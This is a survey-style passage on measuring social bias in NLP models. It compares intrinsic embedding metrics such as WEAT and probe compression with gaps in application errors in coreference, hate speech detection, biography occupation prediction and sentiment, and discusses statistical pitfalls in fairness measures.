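Some later papers, including *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues) and *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), print the formula with the largest cosine in place of the average. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) prints the averages. The two versions can give different results. For example, a word with a cosine of 0.4 with "he", "him" and "she" and 0 with "her" has an association of 0.2 using averages and 0 using maxima. The change to the largest cosine is probably a misprint, since Goldfarb-Tarrant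 and colleagues describe the test in words as a difference in mean similarity.

The test is also sensitive to the choice of words and how often they occur, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that it systematically overestimates bias.

### Making embeddings more and less biased on purpose

Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that embeddings contain human-like associations. In 2020, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argued that researchers had started using it to predict bias in applications without checking whether it could.

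To test whether bias in an embedding predicts bias in the application, researchers produced many versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings with different amounts of bias. One method was to remove sentences from the training text. Removing some sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" made the embedding less stereotyped, while removing sentences such as "She was a talented analyst" made it more so. The other method edited the finished vectors, moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" farther apart or closer together. For each version, the researchers computed WEAT, a measure of embedding bias, then trained an application with the vectors held fixed and measured the gap in its precision and recall.

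The applications were the neural coreference system from the WinoBias study and a classifier that detects hate speech in tweets. For hate speech in English, the gap is between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. The Spanish tests cover hate speech against women and against migrants. If WEAT reliably predicted bias in the applications, every test would show a clear positive correlation between the two.

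| Application and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive after editing vectors and negative after changing the text | The same pattern, but stronger |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in part of the data | Positive for recall, only after changing the text |

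The best result came from coreference with word2vec, where the test and the application have the most in common because both involve work-related words. Results with fastText may be harder to predict because fastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments the word shares with others, so editing one word affects many others.

The hate speech results also suggest that the choice of embedding can affect bias in the application even when WEAT doesn't predict how. With unmodified fastText embeddings, the classifier's precision was 10 points higher on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while with unmodified word2vec it was 4 points lower. Unless this difference is chance variation between training runs, switching embeddings reversed the gap.

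Grammatical gender can also distort the measurement of bias. An earlier Spanish translation of WEAT used nouns for science and art that are almost all grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" and "novela". Words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie close together in an embedding, so the translated test partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rewrite the word lists before using the test.

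### Matching the word lists to the application

The three English tests in that study compare career with family, mathematics with art, and science with art, whereas WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao suspected that the correlations were weak because the embedding and application measures covered different stereotypes. So in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, they took WEAT's words from the application's test data. For WinoBias, they used its occupations with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group.

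They then made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and ranked them by WEAT and by the gap in F1. The table gives the rank correlations between the two measures.

| Gap in F1 | word2vec, matched words | word2vec, standard words | fastText, matched words | fastText, standard words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias Type 1 | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| WinoBias Type 2 | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
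| Hate speech, gender | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

WEAT predicted the coreference results well with matched words, even for fastText. The moderate word2vec correlation from the earlier study disappeared when the standard words were used.

However, switching to matched words changed both the bias measure and the edits to the embeddings. Katô and Miyao also used the matched words, with similar words added, to make the embeddings more or less biased, whereas for the comparison with standard words they edited the embeddings using the standard lists. Moving "art" away from "she" may hardly affect how a coreference system treats "secretary", which would leave little variation for any score to predict. The high correlations therefore show that WEAT can track deliberate changes to the words an application depends on, but not that it can rank embeddings without such edits.

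The coreference system was also unfair when the WEAT score was zero, with an F1 difference of about 0.1, or 10 points on the scale used for WinoBias earlier. This is plausible because the system also learned from OntoNotes, where most of the people are men. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT as a replacement for WinoBias.

For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped, perhaps partly because of the use of F1. If an embedding places words about one group closer to hateful words, the classifier should label more of the tweets in that group as hateful. The extra false alarms would lower precision, but catching more real hate speech would raise recall, and the two effects could cancel out in F1. The separate correlations for precision and recall have the expected signs in all eight comparisons, which cover gender and race with both kinds of embedding. But they are weak, between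 0.09 and 0.33 in absolute value, and only one is statistically significant.

Katô and Miyao suggest another reason. A hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the classifier needs more than the positions of a few words in the embedding, whereas WinoBias depends much more directly on how close an occupation is to a pronoun.

### Fine-tuning without the pretrained bias

The vectors in these experiments stayed fixed while the application was trained. Fine-tuning a contextual encoder also changes the representation, so biases from pretraining might disappear and new ones might form. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on scrubbed biographies.

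Their intrinsic measure compares sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". For an occupation *y*, it is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{she}, y)}{\pi(\text{she}, y)} - \log\frac{p(\text{he}, y)}{\pi(\text{he}, y)},$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the sentence, and *π* is the probability with the occupation hidden, which corrects for one pronoun being more common. Their extrinsic measure is the logarithm of women's true positive rate (TPR) divided by men's. Across the 28 occupations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.43.

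Steed and colleagues then changed RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. In the most drastic version, they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones. Accuracy fell from 86.3 to 80.4 percent, but the gaps followed almost the same pattern across occupations as before, with a correlation of 0.93. They also projected out gender directions at up to 50 times the usual strength. This greatly changed the intrinsic scores, but the new gaps had a correlation of 0.96 with the original ones. The classifier still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female surgeons.

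Steed and colleagues conclude that the original correlation of 0.43 arises mostly because the same occupations skew toward women in both the pretraining text and the biographies. In a regression that included both the intrinsic score and the share of women in an occupation's biographies, a 10 percent increase in that share was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in women's TPR relative to men's. Lowering the intrinsic score by 0.3, as the projection did for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent.

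But that share is probably not the direct cause of the gaps. When Steed and colleagues removed biographies of the majority gender to balance the training data, the gaps kept almost the same pattern (a correlation of 0.94). The wording of the biographies may matter more. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of the study with BERT and also found that balancing didn't help. But when they deleted 75 words close to "he" or "she" in BERT's embedding space, the gap shrank for every occupation.

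Pretraining had a clearer effect on the detection of toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Classifiers often mistake harmless comments that mention terms such as "gay" for toxic ones. Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of such terms from the training comments. The pretrained model's false positive rates for the different terms still followed the original pattern, with a correlation of 0.93. Without pretraining, the correlation dropped to 0.09. The associations evidently came from pretraining, and the training comments no longer contained anything to replace them.

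### Rankings of 28 models

Kaneko and colleagues compared intrinsic and extrinsic scores across models rather than occupations. They used seven pretrained models and three debiased versions of each, 28 in total. The three intrinsic measures count how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one that goes against the stereotype. They differ mainly in which words' probabilities they include.

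The extrinsic measures come from three tasks. The first is predicting occupations from biographies. The second is rating how similar two sentences are, where a biased model might rate "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". The third is inference, where a model should not conclude from "The accountant ate a bagel" that a man ate a bagel.

The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In each cell, the first figure uses intrinsic scores measured before fine-tuning, and the second uses intrinsic scores measured after.

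| Task | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | −0.02 → 0.24 | −0.17 → −0.17 | −0.20 → 0.11 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53 → 0.38 | −0.08 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.17 |

Only the figures 0.53, 0.38 and 0.30 are statistically significant. For occupations, even the best figure, 0.24, means the two measures agree on about 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by guessing. One debiasing method improved a BERT model on all three intrinsic measures but made it worse on all three tasks.

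The mismatch that Katô and Miyao identified may also explain some of these results, since the intrinsic scores are based on sentences about race and religion as well as gender, while all three tasks measure gender bias.

The debiased models in this study relearned biases during fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) was more optimistic. In that study, researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with a debiasing objective, then gave it a new classification layer and fine-tuned it on another task without that objective. This reduced bias in the second task, including when that task was occupation prediction or coreference. Kaneko and colleagues reply that the 2020 paper's evidence on gender stereotypes comes from one model and two datasets.

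### How easily a probe can extract gender

The intrinsic scores so far measure associations. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, instead measured how easily a probe can learn gender from the vectors. They trained the probe on growing parts of the data and tested it on people it had not yet seen. If *pᵢ* is the probability that it gives to the true gender of person *i*, the score, called compression, is essentially

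$$\text{compression} = \frac{n}{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i}.$$

Compression is the number of bits needed to record the genders of *n* people without the probe's predictions, if both genders are equally common, divided by the number needed with them. If the probe reduces 1,000 bits to 250, the compression is 4. Unlike plain accuracy, compression is higher when the probe needs fewer examples to learn gender.

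Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the biographies. One was unchanged, one was scrubbed, and two had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, achieved by removing biographies of the majority gender (subsampling) or repeating those of the minority (oversampling). They also computed CEAT, a version of WEAT for contextual encoders. The last two columns show the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women, first for the original classifier and then after they retrained only its last layer on the unchanged biographies.

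| Training biographies | Compression | CEAT | Gap correlation | Gap correlation, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to work best, but it hardly changed the encoder's compression. Most of the correlation returned when the last layer was retrained on the unchanged biographies. The improvement was mainly in that layer, so reusing the encoder for another task could bring the bias back. Compression partly indicated this risk, while CEAT scores barely differed among the four models.

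Subsampling may have helped here, but not in the study by Steed and colleagues, because they had already scrubbed pronouns from the biographies they used. Subsampling balances the data, which gives a classifier less reason to use pronouns when choosing an occupation.

High compression doesn't always reflect something the model learned. RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than that of the model fine-tuned on unchanged biographies, presumably because even an untrained network preserves some information about the pronouns.

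Compression predicted coreference results better than occupation results. In coreference, it accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the WinoBias F1 difference, compared with 25 percent for CEAT. In occupation prediction, it accounted for 5 percent of the variation in the total TPR gap before Orgad and colleagues retrained the last layer and 45 percent afterward.

The 82 percent is based on only four ways of preparing the training text. The two that included gender-swapped text gave low compression (about 1.5) and small F1 differences (about 2.4 points), while the two without it gave higher compression (about 2.0) and larger differences (about 7 points). The result therefore mostly reflects the difference between training with and without gender-swapped text, and compression might be less accurate for ranking a wider variety of models.

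### The same score on different data

The link between compression and occupation errors also depends on the texts used for probing. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) used the same models fine-tuned on biographies to re-examine the strongest correlation that the earlier study had found for occupation prediction. This correlation was between compression and the sufficiency gap, which compares the true occupations of women and men to whom the classifier gives the same label. With compression computed on the biographies, *r*² was 0.567. When they computed it on WinoBias sentences instead, *r*² fell to 0.025, even though the models and their errors were the same.

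Compression therefore depends on the text used to measure it as well as on the encoder. A model fine-tuned on biographies may encode gender differently in a biography and in a short sentence about a physician and a secretary. This makes compression less useful in practice, because a developer can't score an encoder once on standard sentences and expect the result to hold for every application. A developer who needs data from the application anyway could often test the application directly, although that requires correct occupation labels, while compression requires only gender labels.

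Extrinsic measures also depend on the test data. Orgad and Belinkov evaluated the same type of classifier on the original test biographies and on two versions, one oversampled and one subsampled to have equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between the gap in true positive rate and the share of women hardly changed (0.78 on the original data and 0.75 on both balanced versions). The correlation for the precision gap went from 0.71 on the original data to −0.80 with oversampling and −0.89 with subsampling.

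A hypothetical example shows how precision can reverse. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of female nurses and 80 percent of male nurses, and wrongly labels as nurses 2 percent of the women and 0.5 percent of the men who are not nurses.

| Nurses in the test data | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 1,000 women, 10 of 1,000 men | 82% | 62% |
| 50 of 1,000 women, 50 of 1,000 men | 70% | 89% |

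The classifier behaves the same way on the original and balanced data. In the original data, so few men are nurses that even a few false positives make up a large share of the men labelled "nurse". In the balanced data, women's higher false positive rate has more effect.

The sufficiency gap is even less stable. It was 1.94 on the original test data, 0.74 with oversampling and 9.15 with subsampling. The *r*² of 0.567 was therefore calculated with an extrinsic measure that depends heavily on the balance of the test data. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets and several extrinsic measures. About a third of the 36 papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures.

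### An unimportant embedding or a poor measure?

A weak correlation could mean that the embedding has little effect once the application has learned its task, or that the intrinsic score fails to measure the bias that affects the application. Correlations alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict a weak correlation. Experiments that change the representation and then measure the application's errors can distinguish them, since they don't rely on any intrinsic score.

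For biographies, the best such experiment is the one without pretraining. The gaps had almost the same pattern without any biases RoBERTa had acquired before fine-tuning, however one measures those biases. The training data, hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies, are enough to produce that pattern.

The embedding matters for coreference with fixed vectors, because two of the studies described earlier removed between a third and three quarters of the Type 1 difference by changing only the vectors. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) likewise found that changing the gender bias in a small language model's input embeddings changed the model's bias in later use. If an intrinsic score doesn't vary with the WinoBias results in such cases, the score or its choice of words is probably at fault. The experiment with toxic comments shows that pretraining can also matter after fine-tuning, if the labelled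 data contain little information about the group.

Orgad and Belinkov's comparison isolates the measure because only the text used to compute it changed. Similarly, a survey by Delobelle and colleagues found that many intrinsic measures for language models are incompatible with one another and depend heavily on the sentence templates, word lists and encoder vector chosen. They recommend testing applications instead of using measures based on embeddings.

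Even a perfect intrinsic measure would miss changes in bias that come from the classifier trained on the embeddings. Orgad and colleagues also trained an occupation classifier on a frozen RoBERTa, and subsampling the biographies still reduced its gaps. The encoder did not change, so any score computed from its vectors would have been the same with and without subsampling. The same applies to the LEACE experiment, where refitting the classifier to the same edited vectors widened the gap again.

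Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested nine embedding models on CVs in 2026. The rank correlation between leakage after scrubbing and the TPR gap is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

Many current applications prompt a language model without fine-tuning it, so no task-specific training overrides what it learned earlier. Its original biases may therefore predict its behaviour better than they would after fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found moderate to strong correlations between models' original biases and their biases when prompted to do tasks such as coreference.

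## How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Testing the finished application avoids the weaknesses of intrinsic scores, but researchers must then reduce thousands of predictions to a few numbers. Studies of the three tasks use eight main measures to do this, and the same classifier can look fair by one and unfair by another.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | Correct labels? | Group labels? | Matched pairs? | What can go unnoticed |
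|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap for one class | Yes | Yes | No | False positives; gaps in other classes |
| Root mean square of the TPR gaps | Yes | Yes | No | Which group does worse, and in which classes |
| Gap in overall accuracy | Yes | Yes | No | Opposite gaps that cancel |
| Correlation of TPR gaps with the share of women | Yes | Yes | No | The size of the gaps |
| Difference in predicted distributions | No | Yes | No | Whether the predictions are right |
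| Pro- minus anti-stereotypical F1 | Yes | Built into the sentences | Usually | Which occupation causes the errors; how often such sentences occur |
| Share of predictions that flip | No | Built into the pairs | Yes | Proxies; whether the flips cause more errors for one group |
| Mean score shift | No | Built into the pairs | Yes | Opposite shifts that cancel; whether either score is right |

Orgad and Belinkov distinguish performance measures, which compare predictions with correct answers, from measures that only track how predictions vary with gender. Testers can find unequal treatment with the second kind, but they need correct answers to count unequal errors. For example, swapping the pronouns in a dentist's biography might change the prediction from "nurse" to "surgeon", but both predictions are wrong.

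Proskurina and colleagues used a related measure that does not require the model to classify anything. They calculated how well their language model predicted the words in women's and men's biographies within each occupation. A model may predict the words in female surgeons' biographies less well than those in male surgeons' and still classify the women as surgeons, so this measure doesn't count classification errors either.

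### One classifier, several verdicts

Suppose a classifier has the following true positive rates (TPRs). The figures for surgeons come from De-Arteaga and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Occupation | Women's TPR | Men's TPR | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| Surgeon | 54.5% | 71% | −16.5 |
| Teacher | 78% | 78% | 0 |

The mean gap is (10 − 16.5 + 0)/3, or about −2 points, which suggests that the classifier treats women and men almost equally. The root mean square is much larger:

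$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2 + (-16.5)^2 + 0^2}{3}} \approx 11.1.$$

The gap in overall accuracy equals the mean TPR gap if women and men are both spread evenly over the three occupations. But if 60 percent of the women are nurses and 10 percent are surgeons, 10 percent of the men are nurses and 60 percent are surgeons, and everyone else is a teacher, overall accuracy is almost nine points higher for women than for men, even though no TPR has changed.

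In the biography collection, women make up 91 percent of nurses, 60 percent of teachers and 15 percent of surgeons. The correlation between these shares and the gaps is almost exactly 1, which strongly suggests that the errors follow the gender balance, but the correlation does not measure how large the gaps are.

The TPRs alone don't determine the difference in predicted distributions, which also depends on the labels that misclassified people receive.

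In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) used the root mean square for the biographies because it gives more weight to large gaps, which they most wanted to reduce.

Very different patterns of gaps can have the same root mean square. Across 28 occupations, a value of 11.1 points could mean a gap of 11.1 points in every occupation, or a gap of 59 points in one and none in the others. Romanov and colleagues therefore also report the largest gap. In their word-based classifier, scrubbing lowered the root mean square from 17.3 to 11.1 points and the largest gap from 51.1 to 38.5.

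They also tried to reduce bias without using gender labels. During training, they penalised the classifier if its probability for a person's true occupation varied with the embedding of the person's name. The stronger setting of one version lowered the root mean square of the gaps from 17.3 to 16.9 points, but the largest gap rose from 51.1 to 51.2. Both changes are tiny, but they show that a lower combined gap does not guarantee any improvement for the group with the worst results.

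### Chance in small groups

A TPR calculated from a sample of *n* people has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where *p* is the TPR. If the test set contains only 40 female surgeons and the classifier's TPR for them is 54.5 percent, the margin is about 15 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 70 percent.

The margin on the gap is even wider, because the men's TPR is uncertain too. With 40 women and 234 men, about the same ratio as in the biographies, it is 16.5 points. This is as large as the gap itself, so chance could almost explain the whole gap. The actual test set has about 490 female and 2,800 male surgeons, which reduces the margin to about 5 points and makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

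Small samples make a single gap uncertain in both directions, but they push the root mean square upwards. Squaring turns chance gaps in either direction into positive numbers, so on average

$$E[\hat{g}^2] = g^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat{g}),$$

where *g* is the true gap and *ĝ* the measured one. Imagine a perfectly fair classifier with a TPR of 78 percent for everyone. If each occupation had 40 women and 234 men in the test set, the root mean square gap would be about 7 points from chance alone. The Llama models' combined gaps may be inflated in this way.

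Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six common measures of differences between groups, including the variance and the difference between the best and worst groups. They did not examine the root mean square TPR gap, but their correction for the variance, which subtracts the average sampling variance, also applies to it. In the imagined test set, this correction would reduce a measured gap of 11.1 points to about 8.6.

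Putting a margin of error around such a summary is harder. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the test data and recalculates the summary each time. But each new sample adds its own chance variation to that of the original. Lum and colleagues simulated a classifier that was equally accurate for 100 groups of 50 people each. In 1,000 simulations, the bootstrap intervals never included the true between-group variance of zero, even when the researchers corrected each new sample for one of the two sources of variation. When they corrected for both, 99.7 percent of the intervals included it.

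They then tested an income classifier on US census records. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, while the corrected ones included zero. A company that relied on the uncorrected figures might have given up accuracy to fix a gap that did not exist.

### How large a test set must be

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how many sentences a tester needs before concluding that a coreference system is biased. The calculation uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average without assuming a particular distribution. To show that a measured difference *δ* is not zero, the number of sentences must satisfy

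$$n > \frac{\left(2\sigma^2 + \frac{2C}{3\gamma}\,\delta\right)\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}{\delta^2}.$$

Here *C* is the penalty for an error (1), *γ* is the smaller group's share of the sentences (0.5) and *ρ* is the confidence level (0.95). *σ*² is the variance of each sentence's contribution to the difference, which Ethayarajh sets to its largest possible value, 4. If a system is 5 points more accurate on pro-stereotypical sentences, the formula requires 8.067 × 3.689/0.0025, or about 11,903, sentences. That is 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, whose 3,160 sentences are enough only for differences of at least 9.75 points.

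Each published WinoBias result uses even fewer sentences, because the two halves and the two sentence types are treated separately. If the types are equally common, each result comes from about 790 sentences, and the formula then requires a difference of nearly 20 points. Only three of the six differences reported on the development half are that large, although all six were significant in the paper's own test.

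The formula is very conservative. The variance reaches 4 only if the system gets every sentence wrong and the numbers of pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences vary by chance. In WinoBias, those numbers are equal by design. With equal numbers, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,540 sentences under the standard formula for comparing two percentages, even in the least favourable case.

Pairing reduces the requirement further, because both versions of a sentence are otherwise equally difficult. If a system solves 10 percent of pairs only in the pro-stereotypical version and 5 percent only in the anti-stereotypical one, about 230 pairs would be enough.

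That figure is too optimistic because it treats the pairs as independent, although WinoBias reuses the same 40 occupations. The number of sentences needed in practice is probably well below 11,903, but no simple formula gives it exactly.

Ethayarajh's own check also suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary. It used sentence pairs from ten genres and compared the rate of disagreement among human annotators in one genre with the rate in the rest. Even with samples of 100 examples, the 95 percent intervals contained the true difference every time, though they needed to do so only 19 times in 20.

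### Three general forms

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and found 26 measures that compare an application's performance across groups. They showed that 22 of these are versions of three general forms:

- **Pairwise comparison** averages the differences between pairs of groups. TPR gaps and mean score shifts have this form.
- **Background comparison** compares each group with a reference, such as the whole test set or a privileged group.
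- **Multi-group comparison** calculates one number from all the groups at once, such as the standard deviation of their scores.

Each form has a group version, which compares different texts about different people, and a counterfactual version, which compares variants of the same text. The group version of the pairwise form is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d\big(\phi(S_i), \phi(S_j)\big),$$

where *Sᵢ* is the set of texts for group *i*, *φ* is the score calculated on each set, *d* compares two scores and *N* is usually the number of pairs. If *φ* is the TPR and *d* is subtraction, the formula gives the TPR gap. One of the four measures that don't fit comes from the biography study. It is the frequency with which a pronoun swap turns a particular wrong occupation into the right one.

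Small changes to a measure can change the result considerably. If a system misses 2 percent of women and 1 percent of men, the difference is one percentage point, but the ratio is two to one, which makes the system look twice as bad for women. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratios can mislead unless the original rates are also shown. They also found that two influential measures add up the differences for all groups without dividing by the number of groups, so including more groups makes a system look more biased.

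The verdict also depends on which type of error is counted. Czarnowska and colleagues trained RoBERTa to label tweets positive or negative, using data from the 2018 sentiment competition, and tested it on template sentences about eight gender groups. The model wrongly labelled positive sentences as negative markedly more often when they were about cisgender people, but the measure based on false positives showed no difference for this group, so a tester who counted only false positives would have missed the problem.

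Czarnowska and colleagues advise researchers to start from the harm they are worried about, choose measures that reflect it, and report them all, whatever the results. They recommend at least one measure based on final labels and one based on probabilities, because probabilities can reveal differences too small to change a label. Orgad and Belinkov, who also recommend using several measures, found that only two of the 36 papers they reviewed used more than three extrinsic measures for any task.

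Reporting many measures makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, but also makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. Choosing the measures before seeing the results would limit both selective reporting and chance findings.

### What pronouns and names leave out

The biography studies label gender by pronoun, which gives no label for people who use neither "he" nor "she". Race is harder to label because English pronouns do not indicate it. Romanov and colleagues used lists showing how common each first name and surname is among white people. They then assigned each person a race label at random, with a probability that averaged the evidence from the two names. When one name pointed to "white" and the other to "non-white", the two labels seem to have been equally likely. They warn that inferring race or gender can be inaccurate and reductive.

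Random mistakes in group labels make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true TPR gap is 10 points, but 20 percent of the people in each labelled group belong in the other. Each group's measured TPR then mixes the two true rates, and the measured gap shrinks to 6 points. Romanov and colleagues found a combined gap of 5.1 points for race and 17.3 for gender, but part of that difference may arise because the race labels are less reliable.

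Labeling mistakes can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to the classifier's errors. For instance, minority members with names typical of the group might write in ways that the classifier handles badly, while other members do not. Labels based on names would then pick out the members with the worst results. In simulations for *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), larger samples reduced sampling error but did not correct this kind of distortion. Sampling error was still the larger problem in most scenarios, especially for groups that made up less than 1 percent of the people.

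For texts that only mention a group, the labelling method also determines which texts are included. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) first used keywords to identify documents about ethnic minorities and found 136. A program that recognises the names of ethnic groups found only 59.

### Why passing a template test is weak evidence

The WinoBias and Winogender papers both acknowledge that a system can pass their tests and still be biased. If a system gives the same answer for both sentences in each of Winogender's 240 male–female pairs, the true share of pairs that get different answers could still be as high as 1.2 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, even if the pairs were a random sample of English sentences. But Winogender's sentences come from templates, so the result is weak evidence about other sentence patterns, and the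 templates themselves can be flawed.

In sentiment experiments by Czarnowska and colleagues, whether a test found gender bias depended on the model and on the terms used in the templates. When they compared typically female and male names, the model with two labels showed no significant difference (p = 0.87), but a second model, trained on the same competition data with a "neutral" label added, did (p = 0.000003). The two-label model also showed a significant difference when the templates named gender groups explicitly, with terms such as "woman" or "transgender" instead of first names (p = 0.00000001). A developer who tested that model only with names would have missed this difference.

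A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if the groups were treated alike, not how large the difference is. For nationality, the same models scored low on the bias measures, but the differences were statistically significant.

### Unequal errors in the three tasks

Predictions often differ by group in all three tasks, but the sizes of these differences are not comparable. A TPR gap is the difference between groups in the share of real people whose occupation is predicted correctly, a WinoBias difference comes from sentences designed to be difficult, and a mean sentiment shift is a distance along a scale.

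Occupation prediction provides the most direct evidence of unequal errors, because each biography describes a real person and comes with a correct label. It is weaker evidence of what causes those errors, because women's and men's biographies differ in more than gender words.

WinoBias and Winogender include both correct answers and matched pairs, so they can show that a pronoun caused an error, but not how often such errors occur in ordinary text.

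Most of the sentiment tests have matched pairs but no correct scores, so they cannot show which group's errors are larger. The tests that do count errors use reviews with the reviewers' own ratings, or tweets labelled by people who speak the dialect. Like the biographies, these texts differ between groups in other ways too.
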